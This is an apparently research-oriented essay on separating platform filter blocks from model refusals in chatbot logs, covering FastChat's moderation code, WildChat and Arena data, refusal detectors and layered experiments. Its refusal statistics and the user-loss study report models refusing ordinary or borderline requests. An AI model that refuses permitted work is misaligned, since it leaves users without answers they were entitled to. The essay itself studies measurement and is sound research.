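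The filter also treated models differently. In a copy of the function on Hugging Face, it runs by default only if a model's name contains "claude", "gpt", "bard", "mistral-large", "command-r" or "dbrx". A prompt that the filter would replace with the notice for GPT-4 would reach Vicuna unchanged. For sexual content, the function is stricter with Claude, flagging scores above 0.2 instead of 0.3. A prompt with a score of 0.25 would therefore reach GPT-4 but not Claude, unless OpenAI's endpoint had flagged it anyway. To someone reading the log without the code, Claude would seem more likely to refuse sexual prompts.

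An outage could have a similar effect. The function flags every message by default and removes the flag only when OpenAI's endpoint clears the message. After three failed calls it stops retrying and leaves the flag in place, so during an outage even "hello" would be replaced by a moderation notice for the closed models.

In another copy of the code on Hugging Face, the battle page, where users compare two anonymous models, imports the same filter and notice. The function accepts a list of models and turns on the filter if any of them matches. If the battle page passes both names, a flagged prompt in a battle between Vicuna and Claude would reach neither model.

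Images worked differently. In a copy of the vision page on Hugging Face, when the program flags an image, it shows a notice and skips the model, so the block adds no reply to the conversation.

Other people made these copies, and at least one differs from a working system because a line in its image check turns the check off. The copies are good evidence of what FastChat's code could do but weaker evidence of what ran on the Arena on a given day. An older copy of the chat page on Hugging Face has the same replacement step, but its model list includes a GPT-3.5 version from November 2023, three months after collection of LMSYS-Chat-1M ended.

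The filter also appears not to have replaced every flagged message in those earlier months. LMSYS-Chat-1M has 621 conversations with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 2 in which a user's message is flagged. The later code, running with the same classifier, would have overwritten those messages. Either the website handled them differently at the time, or the tags came from a different version of the endpoint than the one the website used. The second explanation is possible because OpenAI released a new version on August 25, 2023.

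The text of the notice is in FastChat's constants file. Researchers studying refusals in Arena data should search the user turns for every wording of it that FastChat has used and set aside the replies that follow.

### Errors and missing fields

The same code has a second weakness that affects refusal counts. When a provider returns an error, the program puts an error message in place of the reply and stops before saving the turn. If the user then leaves, the conversation log has no record of the attempt. If the user writes again and gets an answer, the program saves the whole conversation, with the earlier error message recorded as a model turn.

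A dataset made from such logs would miss most provider blocks on a first message and would attribute some later ones to the model. The misattributed blocks are easy to find because the program adds "error_code" and a number to the message. The dataset can't be used to recover the missing blocks, and their absence makes closed models appear to answer more often than they did on that website.

The program reads only the text and an error code from each piece of a reply. It doesn't save a stop reason, so a sentence that breaks off could have been cut by an output block or by the length limit, which the page sets to 1,024 tokens by default.

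Both copies of the chat page save the time, the IP address and the temperature (a sampling setting) in their logs, but LMSYS-Chat-1M includes none of these. If LMSYS still has its logs, it could publish dates for these conversations, perhaps rounded to protect users, but not stop reasons, because the software never saved them.

System prompts are a smaller problem in the Arena data than in a company's customer service chats, since the Arena was not meant to keep models on one topic. But FastChat puts each conversation into a template chosen by model name, and the release doesn't include the finished prompt. The dataset therefore doesn't show whether two models received different instructions from their templates.

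### What WildChat's public release leaves out

The public version of WildChat-4.8M leaves out conversations that moderation flagged. The full version keeps them, but researchers have to request access. Models refuse most in flagged conversations, so the public version underrepresents refusals.

Kireyev sorted conversations into ten bands by moderation score. In the highest band, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11% of requests, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 42%, and the January 2024 version refused 26%. A researcher with only the public release would lack much of the evidence for these differences.

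As a rough example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 conversations are flagged, that two models refuse 42% and 11% of those, as the November and March versions did in the highest band, and that both refuse 3% of the rest. The 100 and the 3% are invented.

| | November version | March version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in 100 flagged conversations | 42 | 11 |
| Refusals in 900 other conversations | 27 | 27 |
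| Refusal rate in the full release | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| Refusal rate in the public release | 3.0% | 3.0% |

In the public release the two models look identical, although one refuses almost four times as many of the flagged requests.

The selection could also raise the refusal rate if a flag on the model's reply is enough to remove a conversation, because refusals rarely contain anything to flag. Suppose moderation passes 100 borderline prompts, and the model refuses 50 and answers 50. If moderation then flags 20 of the answers and the public release leaves those conversations out, 80 remain and the refusal rate rises from 50% to 62.5%.

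So there is no simple way to correct the public release. Anyone studying refusals should use the full release, or at least state that the measured refusal rate applies only to conversations that passed moderation.

### How Arena users vote on refusals

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied how much users dislike refusals. He started with 57,477 Arena comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the user sent only one prompt, so that each vote was about a single pair of answers.

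To train a classifier, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", which turned up about 6,700 comparisons. He labelled 3,500 responses from these by hand. The five labels were normal answers, refusals for ethical reasons, refusals for technical reasons (such as having no access to live data), and two kinds of disclaimer, in which the model mentions an ethical or technical concern but still tries to answer. GPT-4 Turbo also labelled these responses, and its labels agreed substantially with his (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The classifier correctly labelled 88% of the responses held back for testing.

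Pasch then ran the classifier on all of the nearly 100,000 responses.

| Response | Number | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Against a normal answer, ethical refusals did even worse and won only 4% of the time. Technical refusals won 13%.

None of Pasch's five labels covers text from the platform. He defines an ethical refusal as one in which the model declines for ethical reasons, and his example is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." A filter could show the same sentence as a canned message, and it would get the same label. A reply to FastChat's moderation notice would probably also count as an ethical refusal if it mentioned guidelines, because his rules put ethical reasons ahead of technical ones. An error message could be labeled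 a technical refusal or a normal answer.

This is not a serious problem for Pasch's main question, because voters see only the text, and an unhelpful apology is just as annoying whether it came from the model or a filter. The 8% figure is good evidence about how users receive refusals. It is much less useful for comparing models, since a low win rate for GPT-4 on sensitive prompts could come partly from a filter that didn't run for Vicuna.

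The moderation filter may have caused some of the ties. If both models in a battle received a moderation notice instead of the prompt, both answers would be useless and many users would call it a tie. Ethical refusals do end in ties more often than normal answers. But ties would also occur when both models refused a bad request, so only searching for the notice could separate the two explanations.

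Pasch also found that users were more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive. He measured sensitivity with OpenAI's moderation endpoint. If the dataset contains overwritten prompts, the endpoint would have scored the notice that replaced the request, and some of the worst requests would have been counted as harmless. It is unknown whether this happened often enough to affect his finding.

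### How many users leave after a refusal

Kireyev's study uses LMSYS-Chat-1M and the full release of WildChat to examine how many users stop after a model refuses who would otherwise have continued.

For each conversation, *T* is 1 if the first reply is a refusal and 0 if it isn't. *Y* is 1 if the user then sends another message. *X* describes the prompt, using a numerical summary of its content and its moderation score. The quantity that Kireyev estimates is

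τ = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1]

where *Y*(1) is what the user does after a refusal and *Y*(0) is what the same user would have done after an answer. The average covers only conversations that the model actually refused. A τ of −0.10 would mean that refusals drove away 10 in every 100 of those users.

Nobody can observe *Y*(0), what a refused user would have done after getting an answer, so Kireyev compares refused users with people who sent nearly the same prompt to the same model and got an answer. This works because a model's output is partly random. A request for a story based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another, appears ten times, identically worded, in the GPT-4 Turbo data. The model refused it nine times and wrote the story once. If only chance decided which user got the story, any difference in what the users did next should come from the refusal.

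The study covers 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset, 13 of which have enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Comparing similar prompts changed the estimates substantially. For Koala-13B, an open model, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but this gap fell to 3 points after the adjustment because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway.

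A filter could break this method. It requires that for any prompt the chance of a refusal is above 0 and below 1:

0 < Pr(*T* = 1 | *X*) < 1

A deterministic input filter either always blocks a given prompt or never does, so a blocked prompt has no answered copy to compare it with. Nearly identical prompts could still get different results, but only because of a difference in wording, such as one explicit word. Users who chose that word may be more or less persistent than those who didn't, and the method would then wrongly attribute that difference to the refusal.

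This objection is an inference from Kireyev's method, not one of his findings. He does warn that an unmeasured feature of style, or a sign of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training) that the content summary misses, could affect both the refusal and the user's next step. A word that triggers a filter would also affect both.

An output filter would cause a subtler problem. It checks the reply, which varies by chance, so the same prompt could pass once and be blocked the next time. The comparison between users would still be fair, but the study would report the effect of a block as the effect of a model refusal.

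There are several reasons to think that filters did not produce most of Kireyev's results:

- The four LMSYS models in the main results are all open models, which the provider filters couldn't reach and which FastChat's filter skipped by default.
- Identical prompts often got different results, as in the *Encanto* case. This counts against a deterministic input filter, though not against every filter, since Moonshot's blocked a prompt that it had passed twice before.
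- Many GPT-3.5 users responded to a refusal by sending an empty message, and this frequently produced the content that the model had just refused. An input filter that checked the whole conversation would probably have blocked the second attempt as well.
- Kireyev repeated the analysis without prompts whose estimated chance of refusal was below 10% or above 90%, which would remove many that a filter always blocks. The typical estimate moved by about one percentage point.

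In the study, refusals by a single fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024, apparently because people were asking for different things. The model's weights had presumably not changed. A stricter filter or a new hidden instruction could also have caused the rise, but when Kireyev added the date to the information about each prompt, it barely improved the prediction of which prompts the model refused. Nobody could run this check on LMSYS-Chat-1M because it has no dates.

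The refusal label also has problems. Kireyev used GPT-5.4 mini as the judge model, with a second judge for conversations that OpenAI's content filter stopped the first from reading. The label covers refusals for safety, policy and lack of ability, so the measured negative effect of a refusal is an average over replies that users may feel quite differently about, as Pasch's win rates suggest.

### A study that sets refusals aside

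Potts and Sudhof used WildChat to look for failures that users don't complain about. They started from 478,498 English conversations and removed those that began with an immediate refusal and had no real exchange after it. They also removed conversations that WildChat's metadata labelled as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. They then drew 100,000 of the remaining conversations at random and used Claude Opus 4.6 to label them.

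It found a failure in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong, for example when the model misunderstood the goal or confidently gave a wrong answer.

Removing the refusals makes sense for that question. Potts and Sudhof say that the immediate ones were generally due to invalid input, and a broken prompt followed by an apology reveals little about misunderstandings. But the 79% is then a share of the failures that remain after most of the obvious refusals are removed. Adding them back could raise or lower it, because a refusal would count as an invisible failure if the user quietly closed the page and as a visible one if the user argued with the model.

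Researchers also can't calculate a refusal rate from the sample. It includes refusals later in a conversation and some first-reply refusals that led to a longer exchange. It leaves out the short, abrupt cases, where a researcher would expect to find canned messages and provider errors. The description of the selection doesn't give the number removed, so a reader can't correct for the missing cases.

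The same gap limits tests of newer models. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-prompt conversations from their sample and had current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the prompts. Failures were much less common than in the original replies. But the sample was already missing the prompts that were refused immediately in 2023 and 2024, so the test can't show whether the newer models would answer them.

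## Telling blocks from refusals by their wording

When only the text of a reply survives, its wording is still some evidence of where a refusal came from. A sentence repeated word for word in reply to dozens of unrelated questions looks like a prewritten notice, while a reply that addresses the details of the question seems to be the model's own. Noels and colleagues based a method on this difference. It works on almost any log, but its failures are easy to overlook.

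### Errors, canned refusals and generated refusals

Noels and colleagues studied which political figures chatbots avoid talking about. From an existing collection of model answers, they kept 2,371 people, including politicians, diplomats, activists and military personnel, each with a Wikipedia article in all six official UN languages. Their 14 models, including two versions of Gemini, come from the US, China, Russia, France and Israel. Not every model supports all six languages, so there are 66 responses per person instead of 84, for a total of 156,486.

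The method amounts to these steps:

1. Send each model the request "Tell me about [Person X]" in every language it supports.
2. Look for errors in the API logs. If a moderation error took the place of any valid output, record an *error refusal*.
3. Give each response to a judge model together with a Wikipedia summary about the person. The judge answers "yes" if both texts broadly describe the same person, "no" if they don't, and "refusal" if the response declines to answer or only points to another source.
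4. Set the "no" responses aside as hallucinations, meaning made-up content.
5. Among the refusals, count exact copies. If the same text appears in *n* or more responses, record a *canned refusal*.
6. Record every other refusal as a *generated refusal*.

Hallucinations made up 8.8% of the responses, and refusals made up 3.3%, or about 5,200. The order of the steps matters because the judge's "refusal" label also covers error messages. A researcher who skipped the second step could find the same error text many times and record it as canned.

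The reasoning behind the fifth step is that refusals a model learned in fine-tuning should vary in wording, because the model picks its words partly at random, while a filter's prewritten message stays the same.

| Type | Models that showed it |
|---|---|
| Error refusal | Only DeepSeek and Gemini, and by far the most from Gemini with its default filters |
| Canned refusal | GigaChat and YandexGPT, two Russian models, and rarely Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu |
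| Generated refusal | All models, most often YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral |

The first row is the most reliable because it depends on what the API reported, not on wording. The second is plausible. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites have information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page, as a prewritten notice from a search company might.

The third row is a mixture. The judge marked Gemini's reply about Michael Collins as a refusal when it said that two prominent people have that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The judge also marked Mistral's reply about a misspelled "Clara Petei" as a refusal when it explained that it relied only on its training data. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not know a person, but add that declining to answer instead of inventing something could still be a form of censorship.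 Declining to answer is weak evidence of censorship, because developers also want models to admit when they don't know something.

### The two Gemini runs

The study seems to test safety filters directly. The existing collection contained Gemini answers with every optional safety filter off, and Noels and colleagues sent the same prompts again with the filters at their default setting. Gemini refused much more often in the second run, which they attributed to the filters.

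However, they list Gemini Exp 1114 for the first run and Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 for the second. The model changed along with the filter setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The errors are still good evidence that a filter acted, because a model can't produce an API error by declining. But if the two runs differ in their generated refusals, the cause could be either the filters or the models' different training. Running the same version under both filter settings would have avoided this problem.

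### A worked example of the repetition rule

Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 different questions and 50 of the replies are refusals. In this invented example we know who wrote each one.

| Text | Copies | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| "This topic is not available." | 15 | A filter |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | 11 | The model |
| "We cannot discuss [name] here," with a different name each time | 9 | A filter |
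| Refusals that are all worded differently | 15 | The model |

The filter produced 24 of the 50 refusals and the model produced 26. With *n* set to 10, the first two texts count as canned, so the rule labels 26 refusals as canned and 24 as generated. It attributes 20 of the 50 to the wrong source, counting the model's 11 stock replies as blocks and the filter's 9 personalised notices as model refusals. Each total is still within two of the correct count because these errors nearly cancel out.

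| Threshold *n* | Canned | Generated | Wrong source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| 12 | 15 | 35 | 9 |
| 20 | 0 | 50 | 24 |

A threshold of 12 works best here, but only because the filter's notice happens to be more common than the model's stock sentence. If the model had repeated its sentence 15 times and the filter its notice 11 times, the same threshold would misclassify 35 of the 50.

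The right threshold also depends on the number of questions. A text that makes up 1% of replies would appear about 24 times in 2,371 replies but only twice in 200. Noels and colleagues don't report the *n* they used, and they list the threshold between canned and generated refusals as a possible source of ambiguity in their study. Publishing the number of canned refusals at several thresholds would show readers how much the choice of threshold matters.

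### Models that repeat themselves

Real models do repeat refusals word for word. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The identical GPT-4o refusals mentioned earlier number about 104, and the usual wording was "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Any threshold of up to about 100 copies would therefore classify them as canned, although the API reported no blocks for GPT-4o on these prompts.

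GPT-4o is a closed model, so this doesn't completely rule out a filter that returns its notice as ordinary text. The evidence from open models is better. Llama 3.1 8B gave about 140 refusals without a reason, mostly variations of "I can't fulfill that request," and the larger Llama 3.1 70B had its own stock sentence. The study recorded no blocks for either model.

The actual blocks in that study had no wording to analyse. The study found 58 in 3,200 requests, including 19 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 from Grok 4.20, and identified them by an empty reply or a safety-related stop reason. The models wrote another 2,461 refusals. A researcher who searched for blocks by looking for repeated sentences would have mistaken hundreds of the older models' refusals for blocks and missed the real ones, which were blank.

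*R1dacted* found that the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 model still refuses some political questions about China when people run it themselves. One of its replies begins "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and then describes an AI assistant meant to be helpful and harmless. DeepSeek V2.5 gave Noels and colleagues almost the same reply when they asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They used an API, so the reply could have come from either a filter or the model. The wording doesn't show which, because a downloaded model can produce nearly the same words without the company's filter.

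*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also discusses R1 and notes that open weights make it easier to separate trained behaviour from outside filtering. It calls the boundary "empirically opaque" for closed models. That is a little too pessimistic, since API fields can reveal many blocks, but it is fair for logs that contain only text.

Stock refusals are also becoming less common, which complicates comparisons of models over time. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason, compared with 23% of GPT-5's and 9% of GPT-5.3's. The newer models' wording also varies more. Someone applying the repetition rule would probably conclude that OpenAI had moved from blocking requests with a filter to letting the model decline them, when the main change in these replies was how the models write.

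### Notices that change

The rule can also miss a filter's messages if the operator inserts the user's topic into the notice, rotates between several versions or translates it. If a filter in a six-language study shows its notice 30 times, split evenly between the languages, an exact-match count finds six texts with five copies each. With *n* at 10, all 30 would count as generated refusals, and the researcher would attribute them to fine-tuning.

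Translating every refusal into one language before counting would help with this, as would grouping nearly identical texts, for example by ignoring names and punctuation. But looser matching also catches more of the models' own stock replies. GPT-4o sometimes wrote "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request," and a count that ignored the extra "but" would add these replies to the apparent filter notices, even though there may be no filter.

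It is therefore safer to treat repeated text as a reason to investigate. A researcher can read the most common refusals, search for them in the provider's documentation or the website's code, and check whether an open copy of the model produces them too. If the source is still unclear, the label "repeated refusal, source unknown" is more accurate than "canned".

### When a second model rewrites a blocked answer

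So far, the filter's message has been something that a person wrote in advance. A language model can write it instead. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, tested a system that replaces a blocked answer with new text for that particular request. The researchers work at Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire. In the version they selected, the system works like this:

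1. The main model answers the user's request.
2. A filter checks the answer. If it finds no problem, the user sees the answer unchanged.
3. If the filter flags the answer, a small classifier decides whether the request should get a safer answer or a refusal. A second model, Qwen3-4B, then writes it.
4. The filter checks the new text. If it passes, the user sees it. If it doesn't, the user sees a fixed block message.

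The user never sees the main model's original answer, so a log of what appeared on the screen wouldn't contain it either.

The main test used 1,250 single-prompt conversations. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them. The filter flagged 120 of the answers. In 117 cases the replacement passed the second check, and the other 3 ended in a fixed message. A search for fixed messages could therefore find at most 3 of the 120 output blocks.

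Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 examples of the replacement texts and found that 72 were refusals. These averaged 61 words, while the answers they replaced averaged 326. The phrase "violates our policy" appeared in 39% of the refusals and "I can't assist" in 38%, but the rest of the text dealt with the user's request. Qwen3-4B wrote these refusals to replace the main model's answers when a filter was triggered. Exact matching would normally classify them as generated refusals, and a researcher would then wrongly attribute them to the fine-tuning of GPT-4 or GPT-5.1.

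The study's figures imply that human annotators judged 16 of the 120 flagged original answers harmful and the other 104 safe and relevant. A few of the 104 may already have been refusals, because the annotators' scale also gave credit for refusals that included an explanation. Even so, someone studying the final text could easily conclude that the main model declined requests that it had handled acceptably.

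The other 37 reviewed texts were rewritten answers, which averaged 248 words and kept the harmless part of the request. In a log, the block would be hidden because each would look like an ordinary, perhaps slightly vague, answer from the main model. Reviewers noticed that some replacements in self-harm conversations had lost the original's crisis hotline details, so a researcher could also blame the main model for an omission that the rewriting caused.

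The system's internal labels wouldn't always show which texts are refusals. In a second test, with GPT-5 answering public prompts from ToxicChat, a different filter flagged 230 answers. The system labelled 146 of the new texts as rewrites, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that 31 of these (21%) declined the request. When Hu and colleagues told the second model to rewrite every flagged answer, without the option to refuse, 106 of the 230 new texts (46%) still declined. No human checked these judgments, so the percentages are rough.

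The study doesn't show how many public chatbots rewrite blocked answers. If a chatbot does, only its operator can reliably identify the blocks, and only if the operator saves the original answer and the filter's decision along with the text the user saw.

### What phrase lists and classifiers detect

Many studies only check whether a reply is a refusal and don't try to find its source. The easiest way is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but the lists of phrases take some work to maintain. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* used a hand-compiled list for each model and language, and had to handle DeepSeek's replies to flagged Chinese prompts separately because they contained an error code.

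A list of refusal phrases can flag replies that aren't refusals, such as "I'm sorry to hear that your dog is ill" or an answer that includes "I cannot" in a warning and then goes on to help. It can also miss replies that avoid the question without using any listed phrase. *R1dacted* collected about 10,000 prompts that triggered censorship in DeepSeek R1. The model gave a standard positive statement about China in 97.3% of cases and explicitly refused in only 2.7%, so a phrase list would probably miss nearly all of that censorship.

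Classifiers are better at taking the whole reply into account. A common choice is WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), an open model trained to detect harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. It detects refusals separately from harmful responses because a harm score can't distinguish a refusal from a harmless answer. For example, if someone asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), a correct answer and a mistaken refusal to discuss violence are both harmless.

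To make training examples, Rao and colleagues gave each prompt to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then checked that the responses matched the instruction. They also had GPT-4 write difficult examples, many of them answers that contain warnings but still help the user. On a test of refusal detection, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 out of 100, compared with 71.0 for a keyword list and 98.1 for GPT-4. (F1 combines the share of real refusals that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.)

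The WildGuard classifier was not trained to distinguish a platform block from a model refusal. Its examples of refusals came from models that had been instructed to refuse, so they resemble system-prompt constraints more than the models' own decisions. The labels record only whether each response was a refusal, not who or what caused it.

### How accurate the detectors are

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared WildGuard and phrase matching with human judgment. They collected responses to the 450 prompts in XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar, and three authors independently labelled every response. On the 401 responses where the annotators agreed, WildGuard matched them 96.3% of the time (about 15 errors) and phrase matching 90.0% (about 40 errors).

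These 401 responses are the easier cases, because they exclude every response the annotators disagreed about. On all 450, WildGuard's agreement with the majority label falls to 89.5%. The two percentages imply that it matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49 disputed responses. Random guessing would have done better, so WildGuard's cutoff for a refusal seems to differ from that of most annotators.

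Joad and colleagues give examples of replies that WildGuard labeled as refusals. When a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model replied with a question about what food the friend liked. When a user asked how to get rid of bed bugs, the reply included a disclaimer that, as an AI, the model couldn't give specific pest control advice, but offered general information. Joad and colleagues regard such cases as ambiguous rather than as systematic errors, which is reasonable, since one annotator agreed with WildGuard on 94.9% of all responses. But WildGuard could give a model that often requests more details a higher refusal rate than most human readers would.

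Judge models have the same problem, because their instructions determine what counts as a refusal. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had language models write or edit social media posts and used Llama 3.1 70B to find refusals. It asked the judge whether the text could be a social media post and told it to count empty or gibberish output as a refusal. It ran the judge twice on each text and accepted a single "yes". This approach suits its purpose of removing unusable responses before the analysis. The resulting refusal rates would be less useful as a measure of what the models decline to do, because an empty reply might come from a filter or a technical fault.

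Even a perfect refusal detector wouldn't show whether the model or a filter refused. Suppose a log has 120 model refusals and 80 filter notices. The detector would correctly report 200 refusals, but a researcher who wrote that the model refused 200 times would overstate the count by two thirds. WildGuard's 96.3% doesn't measure this error, so a paper shouldn't cite it as evidence that a count of *model* refusals is accurate.

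In the security study *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) report telling blocks by guardrails (filters around a model) from the model's own refusals with an average F1 score of 98% on new prompts.

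## Experiments that change one layer at a time

A researcher who can still query a system, and not just read its old logs, can send the same request twice and change only one layer. If the model answers a question without a system prompt but declines it with one, the prompt caused the refusal.

An experiment that changes one layer works only if everything else stays the same. In their Gemini comparison, Noels and colleagues turned the filters on but also used a different model version, so they couldn't isolate the effect of either change. A model may also answer a borderline request one day and refuse it the next, so a single pair of requests proves little unless the result is stable when repeated.

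### Filters and models overlap

Suppose a filter flags 30 of 100 requests, and the model would refuse 20 of the 100 on its own. Fifteen requests are in both groups. A website that blocks everything the filter flags leaves 30 + 20 − 15 = 35 requests unanswered.

Researchers can reasonably measure the filter's share in two ways. When they run the filter alone, it stops 30 requests. When they turn it off, the number of unanswered requests falls from 35 to 20, so users get 15 more answers. Researchers should report which of these they measured.

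Many studies measure the two layers separately and don't publish the overlap. If *F* is the filter's flag rate and *M* is the model's refusal rate, the pooled refusal rate *P* still has to lie in a known range:

max(*F*, *M*) ≤ *P* ≤ *F* + *M*

Some studies test only the filter. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran three moderation systems, including OpenAI's endpoint, on real therapy sessions. This shows what the filters would flag, but not whether a chatbot would block the flagged text or what a model would reply.

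A filter's results can also depend on the model. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write television scripts from episode summaries and sent the scripts to OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The endpoint flagged 18.6% of GPT-3.5's scripts and 17.2% of GPT-4's. But some of GPT-4's outputs included an apology for not fulfilling the request, and refusals rarely contain anything to flag. If a model starts refusing more often, the filter's flag rate can fall even though the filter hasn't changed.

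### AI Watchman's separate measurements

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie, Metaxa and Friedler) presents AI Watchman, a system that tests a filter and several models on the same texts. The texts are 3,121 Wikipedia pages, each fixed at one version, and machine-translated Chinese copies. They cover 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 more that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web.

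In the summer of 2025, the system sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint about once a week. Roughly every two weeks, it also sent them to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me". A reply counted as a refusal if it contained an error code or one of a list of refusal phrases.

Asking the model to repeat the page is clever because a compliant answer would be identical to the page. One endpoint check therefore covers both the user's input and a compliant answer.

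| Layer tested | All pages | Chinese sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

Dai and colleagues also wanted to show what a ChatGPT user would experience. They couldn't reach the ChatGPT website through an API, so they emulated it by combining two layers. The emulated ChatGPT refuses a page if either the endpoint flags it or the GPT model refuses it. They used GPT-4.1 for July 2025 and GPT-5 from August.

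The emulated ChatGPT refuses Chinese sensitive topics more than any other category, but GPT-5 itself is not reluctant to discuss Chinese politics. Its refusal rate on these topics was a third of its overall rate. The category has 20 topics with about ten pages each, so GPT-5 refused roughly one page and the endpoint flagged about ten. By the formula above, the combined rate is between 5.2% and 5.6%, and the endpoint accounts for at least nine tenths of it.

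The endpoint's flags don't show political reluctance either. Its most common label for these pages was violence, which also accounted for 81.5% of everything it flagged in the study. OpenAI defines the category as any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which includes a lot of history writing. The topics it flagged most in this group were the one-child policy, an anti-corruption purge and peasant rebellions. It also flagged an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and many pages about police dramas.

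The result is less clear for July, when the emulation used GPT-4.1. That model refused 4.9% of the Chinese topics, so the combined rate could be between 5.2% and 10.1%, and the model could account for almost half of it.

Dai and colleagues also directly tested what happens when only the filter changes. They ran an older version of the endpoint on the same pages and dated that version to July 2024 by matching its output to earlier records. The older version flagged 12 of 3,774 entries (some pages count under several topics), and the 2025 version flagged 90. On a website that blocked every flagged page, this update would have raised the number of blocks more than sevenfold with no change to the model.

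### Does a flag mean a block?

The emulation's weakest assumption is that every flag is a refusal. In experiments in late 2023, Mahomed and colleagues saw ChatGPT show a message normally, highlight it in orange with a warning, or hide it behind a red notice. ChatGPT applied these treatments separately to the prompt and the reply, and it still answered prompts it had flagged.

The endpoint's flags and scores don't distinguish an orange warning from a red notice. The warnings may also have been gone by the time AI Watchman started. In February 2025, heise online's *Model Specs* reported that OpenAI had recently removed notices telling users they were in sensitive territory. The emulation may therefore count pages as refused that a ChatGPT user could have discussed without interruption.

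The emulation could also miss real blocks. It includes only one public classifier, while OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing content with digital fingerprints of known material). It also leaves out any system prompt that ChatGPT adds and the protections for particular accounts. For example, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the company automatically turns on a teen version for eligible accounts that it predicts belong to someone under 18. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that web chatbots moderate more strictly than APIs, which also suggests that an emulation built from API parts will miss some blocks.

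These errors go in opposite directions, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell which is larger. The separate rates for the endpoint and the models are more useful than the combined rate.

Even the separate model rates include some blocks, because the list of refusal phrases for GPT-5 contains the text of OpenAI's biosecurity error, which comes from the platform. In the September 2, 2025 run, the study counted 44 refusals by GPT-5 in 3,774 entries. If ten of those were platform errors, the model's own rate would be 0.9% instead of 1.2%.

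The problem is bigger for DeepSeek. In Chinese, it typically refused with an error code, so its refusal rate on Chinese topics may mostly measure a filter. The English count includes both error codes and refusals the model wrote. The refusal rates for the two languages are almost the same, but the refusals could come from different layers.

A filter could also explain DeepSeek's consistency. Across all the runs, only 3 pages in Chinese and 7 in English were sometimes answered and sometimes refused, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. A thoroughly trained model could be just as consistent, though, so this is only supporting evidence. AI Watchman's website shows the response or error for each page, so other researchers could count the errors separately.

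### One run or a hundred

AI Watchman normally sends each page to a model once per round, which makes it hard to tell a policy change from chance. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30%. The abortion topic has about ten pages, so these rates correspond to two and three refusals.

To check the result, Dai and colleagues sent four pages 100 times each:

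| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | Regularly refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | Newly refused | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | Not refused before | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" | Not refused (the control) | 0 |

In the other 12 runs for "Abortion", the model didn't openly refuse but still failed to repeat the text.

The third row shows why repeats matter. A single request would get an answer a quarter of the time, and a researcher who stopped there might conclude that the model had no problem with the page. The row is also some evidence of a real change. GPT-4.1 answered in both full runs in the weeks before the rise. If it had already been refusing the page 75% of the time, the chance of it answering both times would have been about 6% (0.25 × 0.25).

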